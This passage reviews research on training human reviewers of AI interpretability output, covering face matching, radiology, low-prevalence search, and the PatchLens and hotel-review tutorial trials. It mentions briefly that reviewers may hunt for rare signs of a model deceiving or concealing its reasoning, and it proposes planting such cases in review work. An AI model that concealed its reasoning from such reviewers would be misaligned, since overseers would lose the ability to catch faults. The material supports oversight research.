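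All eleven courses included practical exercises with feedback, so these failures can't be blamed on teaching rules without practice. The courses also taught the anatomy of the face and told people to compare faces feature by feature. Many had people sort features into types, such as round or square faces. Most lacked evidence that the features they taught could distinguish one person from another, and only one course cited any research in support of its material.

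### Teaching only the cues that work

Towler and other researchers later built a course around cues whose value they had measured. They asked professional facial examiners, who make slow and detailed comparisons for criminal cases, to rate how similar 11 features looked in pairs of photographs. The ratings that best predicted whether the photographs showed the same person were those for the ears and for facial marks such as moles and scars, features that novices undervalued. The course tells people to concentrate on these features and, according to *Face matching and metacognition*, to "avoid viewing the face as a whole". It raised novices' accuracy by 6%, almost half of the examiners' advantage over them.

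Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, tested the same course on a harder task, in which one face in each pair appeared to wear a mask over the nose and mouth. They randomly assigned 90 people to this course or to one on conflict resolution. Each person judged 84 pairs before the course and 84 afterwards. People typically spent about 100 seconds on the 14 slides. Those who had learned about ears and marks improved by about 5%.

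The test pairs came from the same photograph collection as two of the tests on which the one-hour courses hadn't improved scores, so easier photographs probably don't explain why this course worked. But Carragher and colleagues tested people immediately after the training, and the method can't help when hair covers the ears.

Comparing features carefully may help only a limited amount if people don't know which features to trust. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* describes an experiment in which people rated the similarity of all 11 facial features before deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. This made them more accurate when the photographs showed the same person but not when they showed different people, so it would not have helped an officer looking for impostors.

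Feedback alone has also given limited results with faces. Carragher and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people whether each answer was right helped only those who had started with the lowest scores. They attribute this to feedback leaving people to work out why an answer was wrong. An arrow marking a hip fracture on an X-ray largely solves that problem, but being told that two photographs show different people gives the learner little idea of where to look next time.

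Pointing out the relevant features does not always help, though. Marris and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 200 people and 90 practice images of livers. One group saw arrows and short descriptions of three features that radiologists said they used, a second learned the features one at a time, a third had both kinds of help, and a fourth had neither. All four groups improved by similar amounts.

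The difference between the ear course and the liver annotations may come from how the researchers chose the cues. The radiologists named features they believed they relied on, and nobody checked how well each one predicted the grade. The examiners' judgments of ears and marks had predicted the right answer in a test. Marris and colleagues also suspect that the radiologists' features are useful only in combination. The tasks differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

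If it is right, course designers should measure which cues predict a correct reading before teaching them to reviewers. Some evidence of this kind supports Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' two rules of thumb for generated descriptions. An untested list of what experienced reviewers say they look for would be a weaker basis for a course.

### Rare targets

Most of these trials used equal numbers of positive and negative cases, but positive cases are usually much rarer in practice. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled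 when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from harmless items, or because they become less willing to report them. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much stricter threshold for reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items, measured by d-prime, did not change significantly. A reviewer affected this way would resemble the stricter one in the earlier d-prime example.

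Professionals were no less affected than novices, as far as the data could show. The size of the average shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data. People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which participants looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that no target was present.

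Most training relies on feedback, which can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a shift nearly one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial than in those that gave none, although the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. The shift was still substantial without feedback. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that a "no" was correct, so people probably learn to expect another "no".

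In some tasks that involve judging one item at a time, people who get no feedback widen a category as examples of it become rarer, including items they would previously have left out. Reviewers who read descriptions for signs of deception might likewise begin to flag mild tact after seeing hundreds of harmless descriptions. Caruso and colleagues report that feedback prevents this widening but tends to make people too strict instead.

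Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer, filming them as they search, and showing them which parts of the display they have not yet looked at. Having two people search has given mixed results. In seven earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, the only remedy that helped was inserting a burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback into a long run of trials with rare targets and no feedback. This also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

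Becker and colleagues tried a variation with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary trials, a T appeared 10% of the time and students got no feedback. Each student completed one set of 250 ordinary trials and another set of 250 with 50 extra trials added, each followed by feedback. For half the students, the extra trials came in one burst, and half of those trials contained a T. For the other students, the extra trials were scattered among the ordinary ones, and all of them contained a T.

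Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The low false-alarm rate may not apply to more ambiguous material. A T is unmistakable when viewed directly, but a reviewer who expects more deception could easily see deception in an innocent description.

Later experiments by the same team suggest that the extra trials work by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback. These scattered trials raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. When people searched for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra trials. Eye tracking indicated that shapes like the frequent target drew people's attention, not that people checked more items.

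Airports insert images of fake threats into luggage scans, and an AI company could similarly mix planted cases into its reviewers' ordinary work. If the results with letters apply, planted examples of a model concealing its reasoning would do little to help reviewers notice other kinds of problems. Planted cases are also not necessarily better than a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan.

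### How often, how long and with how many problems

Chen and colleagues recommend that training images appear as often as they would in practice, which seems to conflict with the research on rare targets. But their experiments don't support applying this advice to the share of positive cases, because half of the hips were broken in every group and only the difficulty and number of images varied. If only 1% of practice cases showed a problem, a reviewer would need 1,000 cases to see ten problems, and would mostly be rewarded for answering "no".

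A more promising plan is to teach reviewers to recognise a problem on a balanced set of cases with feedback, then have them practise on cases where the problem appears at a realistic rate, with some planted cases mixed in. Different evidence supports each stage, and none of these trials tested the two together.

More practice generally helped with medical images, but with diminishing returns. In the liver trial, the average error over the last 20 practice trials fell from 1.36 grades in the first session to 1.16 in the second, then only to 1.11 and 1.07. People who did 90 trials in a single session in one experiment improved about half as much as people who did 400 over four sessions in another. It is unclear from these figures whether spacing helped, because the longer training was also the spaced one. Sha and colleagues also spread practice over four days without comparing it with the same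 amount of practice in one day.

In the face-comparison trials, the content of training mattered more than its length. Three days of general teaching had no detectable effect on casework, while less than two minutes of training on ears and facial marks gave a small improvement on difficult photographs. An organisation that requires a set number of training hours could therefore be measuring the wrong thing.

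### How far the analogy holds

The hip trial had a reliable answer key because surgery had confirmed every fracture. The liver trial had no such independent check, so Marris and colleagues used the average grade from five experts and dropped the 119 of 505 cases in which at least one expert was more than a grade away from that average. The novices therefore learned to match experts on cases where the experts broadly agreed. Much interpretability output similarly lacks a firm independent check. If trainers used experienced reviewers' consensus labels as the answer key for dashboards, people would learn to agree with those reviewers, including when they were wrong. Where possible, feedback from the model's actual activations avoids this problem.

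Learners in the medical trials also studied categories that stay the same from case to case. After 500 hips, a learner can use what earlier fractures looked like to recognize the next one. Someone reading feature dashboards faces a new category on almost every page and has to infer what it is from a handful of examples. Practice on hundreds of dashboards may build good habits, such as checking exactly where the highlight falls, but it can't teach the reader what the next feature means.

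Comparing faces is a closer match in this respect, because each pair shows people the examiner has never seen, and only general knowledge about which cues to trust carries over between pairs. The professional courses show that this knowledge isn't easy to teach, even to motivated staff. Their failure is probably more relevant to training reviewers than the hip trial's encouraging result. Radiology is a better comparison for jobs with fixed categories, such as checking agent traces for one defined kind of error, as long as the error looks much the same across models.

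A trained person may notice in half a second that tissue looks wrong, but nobody can read fifteen text excerpts in that time. Results about quick impressions are therefore more relevant to coloured grids and graphs than to lists of text or paragraphs of English.

The low-prevalence effect seems more likely than the training gains to apply to reviewers, because it depends on what people expect rather than on the kind of image. Researchers have found it with letters, luggage, medical scans and road hazards, and in face matching when people received feedback. Reviewers looking for rare signs of deception would face the same pressure to answer "no". In nearly all of these studies, though, people were asked to spot a target, and a reviewer who interprets a graph or writes a label does more than that.

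## Trials of teaching people to read model explanations

Some trials have taught people to use displays of how a model works, which is closer to a reviewer's job than reading X-rays or comparing faces. The closest is the work on PatchLens, a browser tool for running the logit lens and activation patching on language models. Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop before designing PatchLens, tried a first version on a small group, and then ran a randomised comparison with another teaching tool.

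### A workshop and a pilot with philosophy students

Thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research took part in the workshop. They followed a programming notebook on the logit lens and then used it to investigate a question of their own. Ten students finished, and nine of them found something that looked worth investigating, such as the word "steward" in the middle layers of the pilot example.

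The students had much more trouble saying what their findings meant. The student who found "steward" was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Another generated so many variations of a prompt that there were too many graphs to look at. Ten of the 13 were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps, the usual format for logit lens results, and students struggled to connect the coloured grid to the model's layers.

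When Lincroft and colleagues asked the students what they thought of interpretability techniques, several had no opinion or said they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the workshop's staff. In any course, an instructor's enthusiasm could make reviewers trust a tool more than its output justifies. Some students, who had been the most confident beforehand, also became less confident that they could explain how a language model produces text. The researchers interpret this drop as a healthy correction because the same students were making competent observations, but they had no test scores to check this interpretation.

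Ten students from a later class tried the first version of PatchLens for two hours, after an instructor had briefly introduced the logit lens and activation patching. Nine of them filled in a standard usability questionnaire and gave the tool an average of 51.9 out of 100, where 68 is the usual benchmark for acceptable. Several students had not retained the difference between the two techniques, which is a more serious problem for training because a reviewer who confuses them could easily mistake correlation for cause. The researchers expanded the explanations inside the tool in response.

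### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

For the main trial, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI but were at least moderately interested in how chatbots work. They randomly assigned each person to PatchLens, with a nine-unit guided tutorial, or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of the parts of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Earlier research had found that Transformer Explainer taught people more than blog posts or videos did. Each session took about an hour, and the analysis included 61 people.

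| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 13 knowledge questions | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Different prompts run, not counting the tool's own examples | 211 | 27 |

The PatchLens group scored 1.22 questions lower than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95% interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. PatchLens could therefore have been considerably worse or very slightly better. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 2.2 questions reliably, but detecting one of 1.22 equally reliably would have required about 200 people.

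The comparison also had flaws that may have favoured Transformer Explainer. The people assigned to it were more interested in learning about AI from the start. One question depended on knowing what a model's "weights" are, a term that Transformer Explainer uses but the PatchLens tutorial does not. Without that question, the gap was 0.91 out of 12. When the researchers put back six people they had excluded, mostly for repeatedly changing their answers to the screening questions, the gap on all 13 questions fell to 0.54.

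Nobody took a test before using the tools, so the trial can't show how much either group learned. Both groups scored much higher than the 3.25 correct answers expected from guessing, but 52 of the 61 people used generative AI at least several times a week and may already have known many of the answers.

### Knowing how a model works and reading a display

The 13 questions tested general knowledge about language models. One was about why a chatbot might cite a court case that doesn't exist, and another was about how a chatbot's "memory" of earlier conversations reaches the model. None involved interpreting a logit lens grid or the result of a patching experiment, so a perfect score would not show that a person could read either.

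The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about how accurately people read the displays. The closest evidence is participants' written comments. In the PatchLens group, 38% mentioned difficulty understanding what the rows, layers, cells or values meant, compared with 24% for Transformer Explainer's display. One person spent a long time on patching and wrote, "I don't think I got it to work." Such comments cover only the difficulties people noticed, and the two researchers who classified them often disagreed before discussing their differences (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47).

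A reading test could check whether people know the limits of the logit lens by using the Eiffel Tower example, in which the top word in a cell was a poor guide to what patching that cell would do. The tester would show people the grid and ask what the patch would do. The correct answer would be that they can't tell from the grid alone. Some of the workshop students recognised the lens's limits without prompting, including one who called it "only a partial view".

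General knowledge might still make people better reviewers, but this would have to be tested separately. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting results from lessons on using chatbots. In one study, a short lesson on how language models work did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore correct ones more often. In another, a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a chatbot's answers.

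The PatchLens group rated its own understanding slightly higher than the other group did, but scored lower, although neither difference was statistically clear. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. Self-ratings may therefore help a trainer guess who in a class needs more help, but they are a poor way to compare two courses.

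### Learning to ask questions of a model

The groups differed most clearly in the prompts they wrote. Many PatchLens users took a type of question from the tutorial and filled in their own content. In one tutorial prompt by Lincroft and colleagues, the user claims to have named a favourite colour earlier and leaves the model to fill it in. The model has no access to the answer because its only input is the text it is given. One participant rewrote this as a question about their mother's name. Fourteen people made up their own sequences of worked sums after seeing examples in the tutorial.

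This result shows that beginners will experiment on a model if a tutorial gives them a pattern to follow. It doesn't show that looking inside a model makes people more curious, because each unit of the PatchLens tutorial suggested that users try their own prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opened with a sentence already loaded and worked without any typing. Nine of Transformer Explainer's 29 users never ran a prompt, and 26 of the group's 27 prompts just added words to the default sentence.

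The choice of pattern would matter a great deal for reviewers. In the invented dashboard, the useful experiment was to delete only the clause numbers from a lease. A tutorial could teach the general pattern of removing one suspected cue, keeping the rest, and checking whether the activation falls. People might then reuse it on other features as readily as the PatchLens users reused the question about colours. This is a guess, because Lincroft and colleagues counted and classified the prompts but did not score whether they were good tests of a hypothesis.

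### Tutorials drawn from a text classifier

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used a task with known answers. The data were 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by people paid to imagine a stay. A simple model told them apart 86% of the time, partly by using patterns most readers would not notice. For example, the word "Chicago" suggests that a review is fake, because people imagining a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it.

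The researchers wanted to know whether people could learn such patterns from the model and then spot fake reviews by themselves. They randomly assigned 480 people to a control group without training or to one of five tutorials:

- six written guidelines, such as that fake reviews use more superlatives and genuine ones say more about the layout of the place;
- ten randomly chosen reviews;
- ten reviews chosen to cover as many of the model's important words as possible;
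- ten reviews chosen so that important words came up again after a gap;
- the guidelines together with that last set of reviews.

In the tutorials with reviews, people first guessed whether each review was genuine. They then saw the right answer and the model's prediction, with the ten words that most influenced that prediction highlighted in red or green. Afterwards, everyone judged 20 new reviews without help.

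People who took a tutorial were right about 60% of the time. All five tutorial groups did better than the control group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and the randomly chosen reviews. The published significance tests imply that these two groups scored about six percentage points above the control group, which would put untrained people at around 55%. This estimate assumes that most of the variation between people came from luck on 20 yes-or-no answers. The five tutorials did not differ significantly from one another, so choosing the examples carefully had no detectable benefit over picking them at random.

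Participants' opinions of the tutorials did not match the gains. Of the 400 people who took one, 73.8% called it useful. The tutorial that combined guidelines with reviews had the highest approval, at 90%, but that group's advantage over the control group fell just short of significance. People found the randomly chosen reviews significantly less useful than the guidelines or the combination, yet the evidence of a real gain was strongest for those reviews. A satisfaction survey would have misled a trainer who relied on it, as with the half-day course on comparing faces.

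Before these experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 graduate students use the tutorials and explain their reasoning aloud. Their observations suggest why the gains were small. All 12 students who saw example reviews were confused about why the model treated particular words as signs of a fake, and they invented reasons to help them remember. Seven of the 12 relied on memorised words or simple pattern matching to judge new reviews. The students who had only the guidelines used a few of them but could not remember all six, and wanted them on the screen.

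Highlighting shows that a word matters to the model but not why. Readers who know that people reviewing an imagined hotel stay write in general terms can apply the idea to a review that never mentions Chicago. They can also tell when the word "Chicago" is a misleading cue, as it might be in a review that compares a New York hotel with one in Chicago. Lai and colleagues suggest asking learners to propose reasons why a word matters and test them on the model, but did not try this.

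The experiment measured whether people could spot fake reviews, not whether they could describe the model correctly. The model had also classified all ten selected practice reviews correctly, so people got no practice at noticing its mistakes. That would be a serious gap in training for auditors, whose job is to find where a model goes wrong.

### Checking understanding before the work begins

In Kaur and colleagues' 2020 survey, everyone had access to a tutorial, but hardly anyone could describe what the charts' axes measured. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) gave ten people who worked with machine learning a more demanding tutorial, which took about 40 minutes and included questions to check their understanding. The participants then used a new kind of chart to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles into six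 categories.

The chart displayed the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a piece of information favours one explanation over another:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence under one hypothesis / probability of the evidence under the alternative)

Suppose a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it. The weight of evidence is then log 2, which is positive, so the fever favours flu. But whether the patient probably has flu also depends on how common flu is:

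log odds after the evidence = log odds before the evidence + weight of evidence

If the odds of flu were 1 to 20 beforehand, the fever raises them to 1 to 10, which is only a 9% chance. A reader who looked at the weight of evidence and ignored the starting odds could wrongly conclude that the patient probably had flu.

The check questions showed that seven of the ten participants struggled with starting probabilities, and most eventually ignored them or used them incorrectly. On average, participants spent a third of their tutorial time on this topic. They still went on to answer questions for which the starting probabilities mattered, possibly because the chart displayed them.

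Some people also continued to confuse a negative weight of evidence with a negative input value during the main task, and two of them gave wrong answers as a result. The two can have different signs. For example, an article's negative score for emotional tone could be strong positive evidence that the article is world news. A few practice items in which the signs differ might have exposed the confusion earlier.

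Seven of the ten participants accurately explained why the model had ruled out particular categories. People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give more accurate answers, but careful people may both spend longer and answer more accurately. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had no group that skipped the tutorial or took it without the check questions, so the study can't show that the tutorial or the questions improved anyone's reading. The questions did show which concept the tutorial had failed to teach. All ten nevertheless said they appreciated the tutorial.

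### The length and order of explanations

More explanation can make learners perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players took turns claiming places on a map of islands and won by holding three on the same island or three with the same resource. Some people learned only by playing, and others also saw winning strategies that a computer had discovered, explained in words and pictures.

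People who were given an explanation of a strategy did significantly better than those who learned by themselves if the strategy was short and easy to carry out in their heads. If it wasn't, they did significantly worse than people who had received no explanation. Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to rules that were too complex to learn in the time available and took too many mental steps to apply.

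A shortcut can reduce the number of steps. In noughts and crosses, a player can look for a move that creates two lines, each with two of the player's marks and an empty square, while the opponent has no such line. That guarantees a win because the opponent can block only one line, so the player doesn't have to imagine every possible reply and every move after it. A course for reviewers could similarly teach a few quick checks, such as looking at exactly which token is highlighted, before a long procedure. Lai and colleagues' students had trouble remembering just six guidelines, so a longer list of checks is not necessarily better.

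The order of topics can matter too. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight with a balance scale. An efficient method is to build small sorted groups and repeatedly merge them. Some people learned to merge two sorted groups before they learned to sort, and others learned to sort first. Within each order, only some people received explanations of merging.

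People sorted better if they had learned merging first, and some rediscovered the general strategy of splitting a large problem into smaller ones. Ai and colleagues attribute the improvement to having fewer rules to work out. In their computer version of the task, the sorting procedure takes five rules from scratch but three once merging is available as a single step. The number of possible procedures grows exponentially with the number of rules, so a learner who already knows how to merge has far fewer to consider.

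Merging is part of this sorting method, so the right order for teaching the two is unusually obvious. Interpretability has some similar dependencies. For example, people need to know what a cell in a logit lens grid represents before they can understand what it means to move that cell's activation into another prompt. In a trial by Lincroft and colleagues, 45% of Transformer Explainer users but only 10% of PatchLens users mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, while 10% and 35%, respectively, reported difficulty operating the interface. Because these difficulties were nearly opposite, Lincroft and colleagues propose another trial in which learners study the model's architecture before intervening on it.

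### Worked examples, guided experiments, exploration and feedback

Only one of these trials directly compared styles of teaching. Lai and colleagues found that written guidelines and ten practice reviews with feedback led to about the same accuracy. But ten reviews are very little practice compared with the hundreds of images that novices saw in the medical trials, so this result doesn't show that written guidelines work as well as a full course of practice.

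The evidence for worked examples is mostly indirect. One participant in the weight-of-evidence study described going back to the tutorial's example to see how to answer a new question. The students in Lai and colleagues' study also saw complete examples but could not explain the highlights, so an example probably needs to include the reasoning as well as the answer. An example for a feature dashboard would show the rejected label "legal contracts" and the edited lease that ruled it out.

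When the workshop students explored freely, they made interesting observations but drew few conclusions. Lincroft and colleagues also cite an experiment with interactive demonstrations on four topics. People who explored the demonstrations improved on fairness, diversity and data representation, but their test scores on the topic of language models fell. Scores on that topic also fell among people who had no tutorial on it, so exploration can't have been the only cause. A harder second test or tiredness could explain part of the decline.

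The PatchLens tutorial moved from fully worked examples to partly completed problems and then to independent work, with hints available on request. The researchers tested its guided prompts beforehand to make sure they gave clear results, which was sensible because a beginner can't tell an informative failure from a badly written prompt or a broken tool. But reviewers also need practice with unclear results, since many patches in real work will change nothing. The trial did not compare the tutorial with free use of the same tool, so it can't show how much the guidance helped.

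### Changing the display instead of the reader

Better displays could make some training unnecessary. If a dashboard always showed excerpts from the middle of a feature's range, reviewers would not need to remember to look for them. A new design would also reach every reviewer at once, including those who never took a course or have forgotten what they learned in it.

Lai and colleagues tested both remedies in an experiment. They randomly assigned 480 people to six groups, which differed in whether people received a tutorial and in which of three displays highlighted important words in the reviews they judged. One display's highlights came from the simple model, and the other two used different methods to pick out important words from BERT, an older language model. Two displays coloured words red or green to show whether they suggested a fake or a genuine review. The third, based on BERT's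 attention (how strongly the model links one word to another), showed only that a word was important.

The tutorial and better highlighting both improved people's accuracy. Taking the tutorial explained 4.9% of the variation in accuracy, and the type of highlighting explained 13%. People did best with the simple model's highlights and worst with the display that showed no direction. The percentages imply that moving from the worst display to the best improved accuracy by somewhat less than twice as much as the tutorial did, or at most about twice as much.

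In another experiment, everyone first took the tutorial that combined guidelines with reviews. People who then had no help were right about 60% of the time, and highlights without a direction made no significant difference. Red and green highlights, which did show direction, raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the model's prediction, the guidelines or a statement of the model's accuracy brought no further significant improvement.

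However, people may have done better with the coloured highlights without understanding any more about the model. A reader could count the red and green words and choose the more common colour. This would work when the model was right, but the reader would also repeat the model's mistakes. Only 26 of the 320 people shown red and green highlights in that experiment beat the model on the reviews they judged, and some of those were probably lucky. A display that makes it easier to adopt the model's answer could do harm when a reviewer's task is to find the model's faults.

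Redesign can also create new things to learn. Students in the workshop had struggled with the heatmap, so Lincroft and colleagues replaced it with a grid of readable words, yet more than a third of the people in the later trial still had trouble interpreting PatchLens's display. The researchers did not test the old and new versions on comparable groups, so nobody knows how much the change helped. They also argue that a warning about what a result can't show should appear beside the result, not in an earlier lesson. This seems likely to help people who would otherwise forget the warning, but probably not those who read it and don't see that it applies to their own conclusion.

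Reviewers will probably need both training and a redesigned dashboard. A dashboard can show the recipes and agendas in the middle of a feature's range, but the reader still has to notice the numbering and think of a test. A trial could measure this by giving trained and untrained people either the strongest excerpts alone or excerpts from the whole range. If the wider range helped untrained people as much as the course did, redesign would be cheaper than training. If only trained people benefited from the wider range, an organisation would need both.

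### What these trials did not test

The three studies that taught people to use displays of a model differ in ways that make their results hard to combine.

| Study | Practice | Group without teaching | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchLens | Nine guided units | No | Facts about language models |
| Hotel reviews | Guidelines, ten reviews with answers, or both | Yes | Spotting fake reviews |
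| Weight of evidence | A tutorial with check questions | No | Reading charts about one news model |

None of these trials had people practise repeatedly on feature dashboards. A course could do this using the model's own activations for feedback. On each dashboard, learners would write a label, predict which of several new texts would activate the feature, and then see which ones did. The test would use new features, including some whose strongest examples suggest the wrong label, and an untrained group would take the same test. Researchers would also need to score the written labels, because reviewers write labels in their work and the liver-grading trial suggested that people should practise the kind of answer they will have to give.

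None of the three studies scored people on planted cases in a language model either. The hotel reviews had known answers, but they were about the reviews, not the model. An auditor's test would need a model with a fault the testers had built in, and similar models with no fault. Without the fault-free models, a course could appear to succeed by teaching people to suspect everything.

All three studies tested people in the same session as the teaching, so none shows how long any benefit lasted. This matters most for someone who reads attribution graphs only occasionally, perhaps before a major release, and may forget the course between audits that could be months apart. Testing the same people again after a similar gap, with new items and no refresher, would show how often they need to retrain.

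## Whether the skill carries over from one tool to another

A reviewer who can read feature dashboards will see new features every day, a new model every few months, and eventually a different tool. Practice may prepare people for new features but not for a new model or tool, so a course needs a separate test for each of these three changes.

No published study appears to have trained people on one interpretability tool and tested them on another. Lincroft and colleagues gave each person only one tool so that knowledge of one could not affect results with the other. The evidence on switching tools therefore comes mostly from other fields.

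### New items, new sources and new models

Transfer to new items is the best-documented kind. Novices who practised on X-rays could read new X-rays of the same kind. *Speech perception as an active cognitive process* describes a similar result from an experiment by Schwab and colleagues, in which people listened to a speech synthesizer for eight days and got feedback. They recognised about 20% of words before training and about 70% afterwards, and they did about as well six months later. They never heard the same word twice, so they had learned how the synthesizer pronounced words in general.

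Phonetic learning does not always carry over to a new speaker. In *Nonnative implicit phonetic training in multiple reverberant environments*, people trained by listening to one speaker with the acoustics of three rooms. They improved about equally on new recordings of that speaker and in two new rooms, but showed no improvement with a different speaker. This may be because the training varied the room but not the speaker.

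Switching to a second model may affect reviewers the way switching to a second speaker affected these listeners. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closest to testing this. Five PhD students practised with a feature dashboard on one model, then used it for 30 minutes to explore another. They rated the tool's usability at 79 out of 100, but the study did not measure whether they read the features correctly.

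Some habits from the first model should still work on the second. One feature in that study responded most strongly to mentions of the Space Shuttle and more weakly to the word "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space. A reader who had learned to check the lower part of the range would find such weak, unrelated matches on any model. Strength values carry over less well. The scale ran to about 3 for one feature and about 8 for another, so an activation of 2 was fairly strong for the first feature and weak for the second.

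People can also carry over too much. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) used charts showing how much each measurement contributed to a predicted health risk. One model predicted diabetes and another predicted heart disease from the same measurements. Body mass index counted about equally in both, but age counted 1.6 times as much for heart disease, and average blood sugar pushed the two predictions in opposite directions. In a preliminary study with 16 students, those who saw an explanation of only one model tended to apply its weights to the other.

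In the main experiment, which had 400 participants, some people saw the second model's weights as changes from the first model's, such as "1.6 times bigger". They recalled the second model's weights better than people who saw the two sets separately, and they better understood how the models differed. This format took more mental effort, and one student in the preliminary study called it "a bit complex". A trainer introducing a new model could give reviewers a short list of what has changed since the last one.

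### Why practice sometimes stays narrow

The psychologist Edward Thorndike concluded that transfer depends on identical elements in the two tasks, as Wang and colleagues note. On this account, practice with a dashboard helps people read an attribution graph only to the extent that both involve the same steps. But an element can look identical and mean something different, as in the blood sugar example, and practice can then make people worse.

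Experiments on simple visual tasks suggest that learning can be narrower still. A person who practises judging the tilt of lines in one part of the visual field may improve only there. *The N2pc Is Increased by Perceptual Learning* cites a 1995 experiment in which the benefit did not extend to a spot 2.5 degrees away, little more than a thumb's width at arm's length. Varied practice does not always make the learning more general. In *High Resolution, High Capacity, Spatial Specificity in Perceptual Learning*, Le Dantec and Seitz (2012) trained people at 24 locations, and the trainees still did significantly better there than at 12 untrained locations nearby.

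Other experiments have found broad transfer. *The N2pc Is Increased by Perceptual Learning* reports an experiment in which people practised a visual search task on one side of the visual field. They improved by 52.2%, and 83.1% of the improvement carried over to the untrained side. Most of the improvement remained after 30 days.

How people practise probably explains part of the disagreement. *Within-quadrant position and orientation specificity after extensive orientation discrimination learning* reviews evidence that learning becomes more specific when people do many trials, work at the limit of what they can see, or view the same stimulus repeatedly. A course that had reviewers read the same few very hard dashboards hundreds of times would meet all three conditions.

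Double training can help a skill carry over to another setting. People practise the main task in one setting and a different task in another, and then show the main skill in both. *A supramodal and conceptual representation of subsecond time revealed with perceptual learning* applied this to judging very short time intervals. Practice by ear alone improved people's judgments by eye about 60% as much as practice by eye did. Eight other people alternated the listening practice with a visual contrast task that used the same interval. Their visual timing improved as much as it did with direct practice, though a moderate shortfall could have gone unnoticed with so few people.

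The alternation seems to matter. According to *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity*, people who practised in one location while a second stimulus flashed visibly elsewhere did not transfer the skill to the second location. The proposed reason is that attention to the main task suppresses the other stimulus. Trainers might therefore do better to alternate short blocks of practice on two tools than to show both displays at once, but this evidence comes from flashes and tilted lines and may not apply to paragraphs and graphs.

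### Experts outside their specialty

Forensic examiners offer a more realistic test, because specialists in faces, fingerprints and firearms all decide whether two images have the same source. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of all trades, master of one*, gave 85 examiners and 93 novices 40 pairs of each kind, half of them matching. Everyone also compared prints from imaginary stamping tools, which were new to them all. The table shows average d-prime. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the lead that examiners from the other two specialties had over novices, as a share of the specialists' lead.

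| Images compared | Novices | Other examiners | Specialists | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.19 | 48% |
| Fingerprints | 0.38 | 1.60 | 2.91 | 48% |
| Cartridge cases from firearms | 2.31 | 3.16 | 3.39 | 79% |
| Stamping-tool prints | 1.41 | 2.29 | – | – |

These values would correspond to about 58% correct on fingerprints for an unbiased novice, 79% for an examiner from another specialty and 93% for a fingerprint examiner. The 79% share for cartridge cases is probably too high, because a perfect score on 40 pairs gives a d-prime of only about 3.9 under the usual corrections, which left specialists little room to show their advantage.

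These results look encouraging for reviewers who change tools, but they don't show that training produced the general advantage. People who are naturally good at comparing images may be more likely to become examiners. Studies that follow the same people over time can separate the two explanations. *Identity in the spotlight* summarises such work on fingerprint examiners, who became more accurate with experience but improved little at comparing faces or other images. If that is right, much of the advantage that Growns and colleagues found outside the examiners' specialties probably existed before training.

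*Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task* supports the narrower view. Fingerprint experts looked for the odd one out in a set of images, which is not their usual task. They were more accurate than novices when the images were fingerprints, but had no reliable advantage with upside-down faces and were much slower. Their skill carried over to the new task but not to the new material. However, upside-down faces are strange to everyone, so this may be an unusually hard test of transfer.

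An examiner's rank within a specialty also did little to predict performance elsewhere. Growns and colleagues found a correlation of −0.09 between examiners' scores inside and outside their own field. Training may have made specialists so similar that their remaining differences predicted little. Whatever the reason, an organisation could not assume that its best dashboard readers would also be its best readers of attribution graphs, and would have to test them on graphs.

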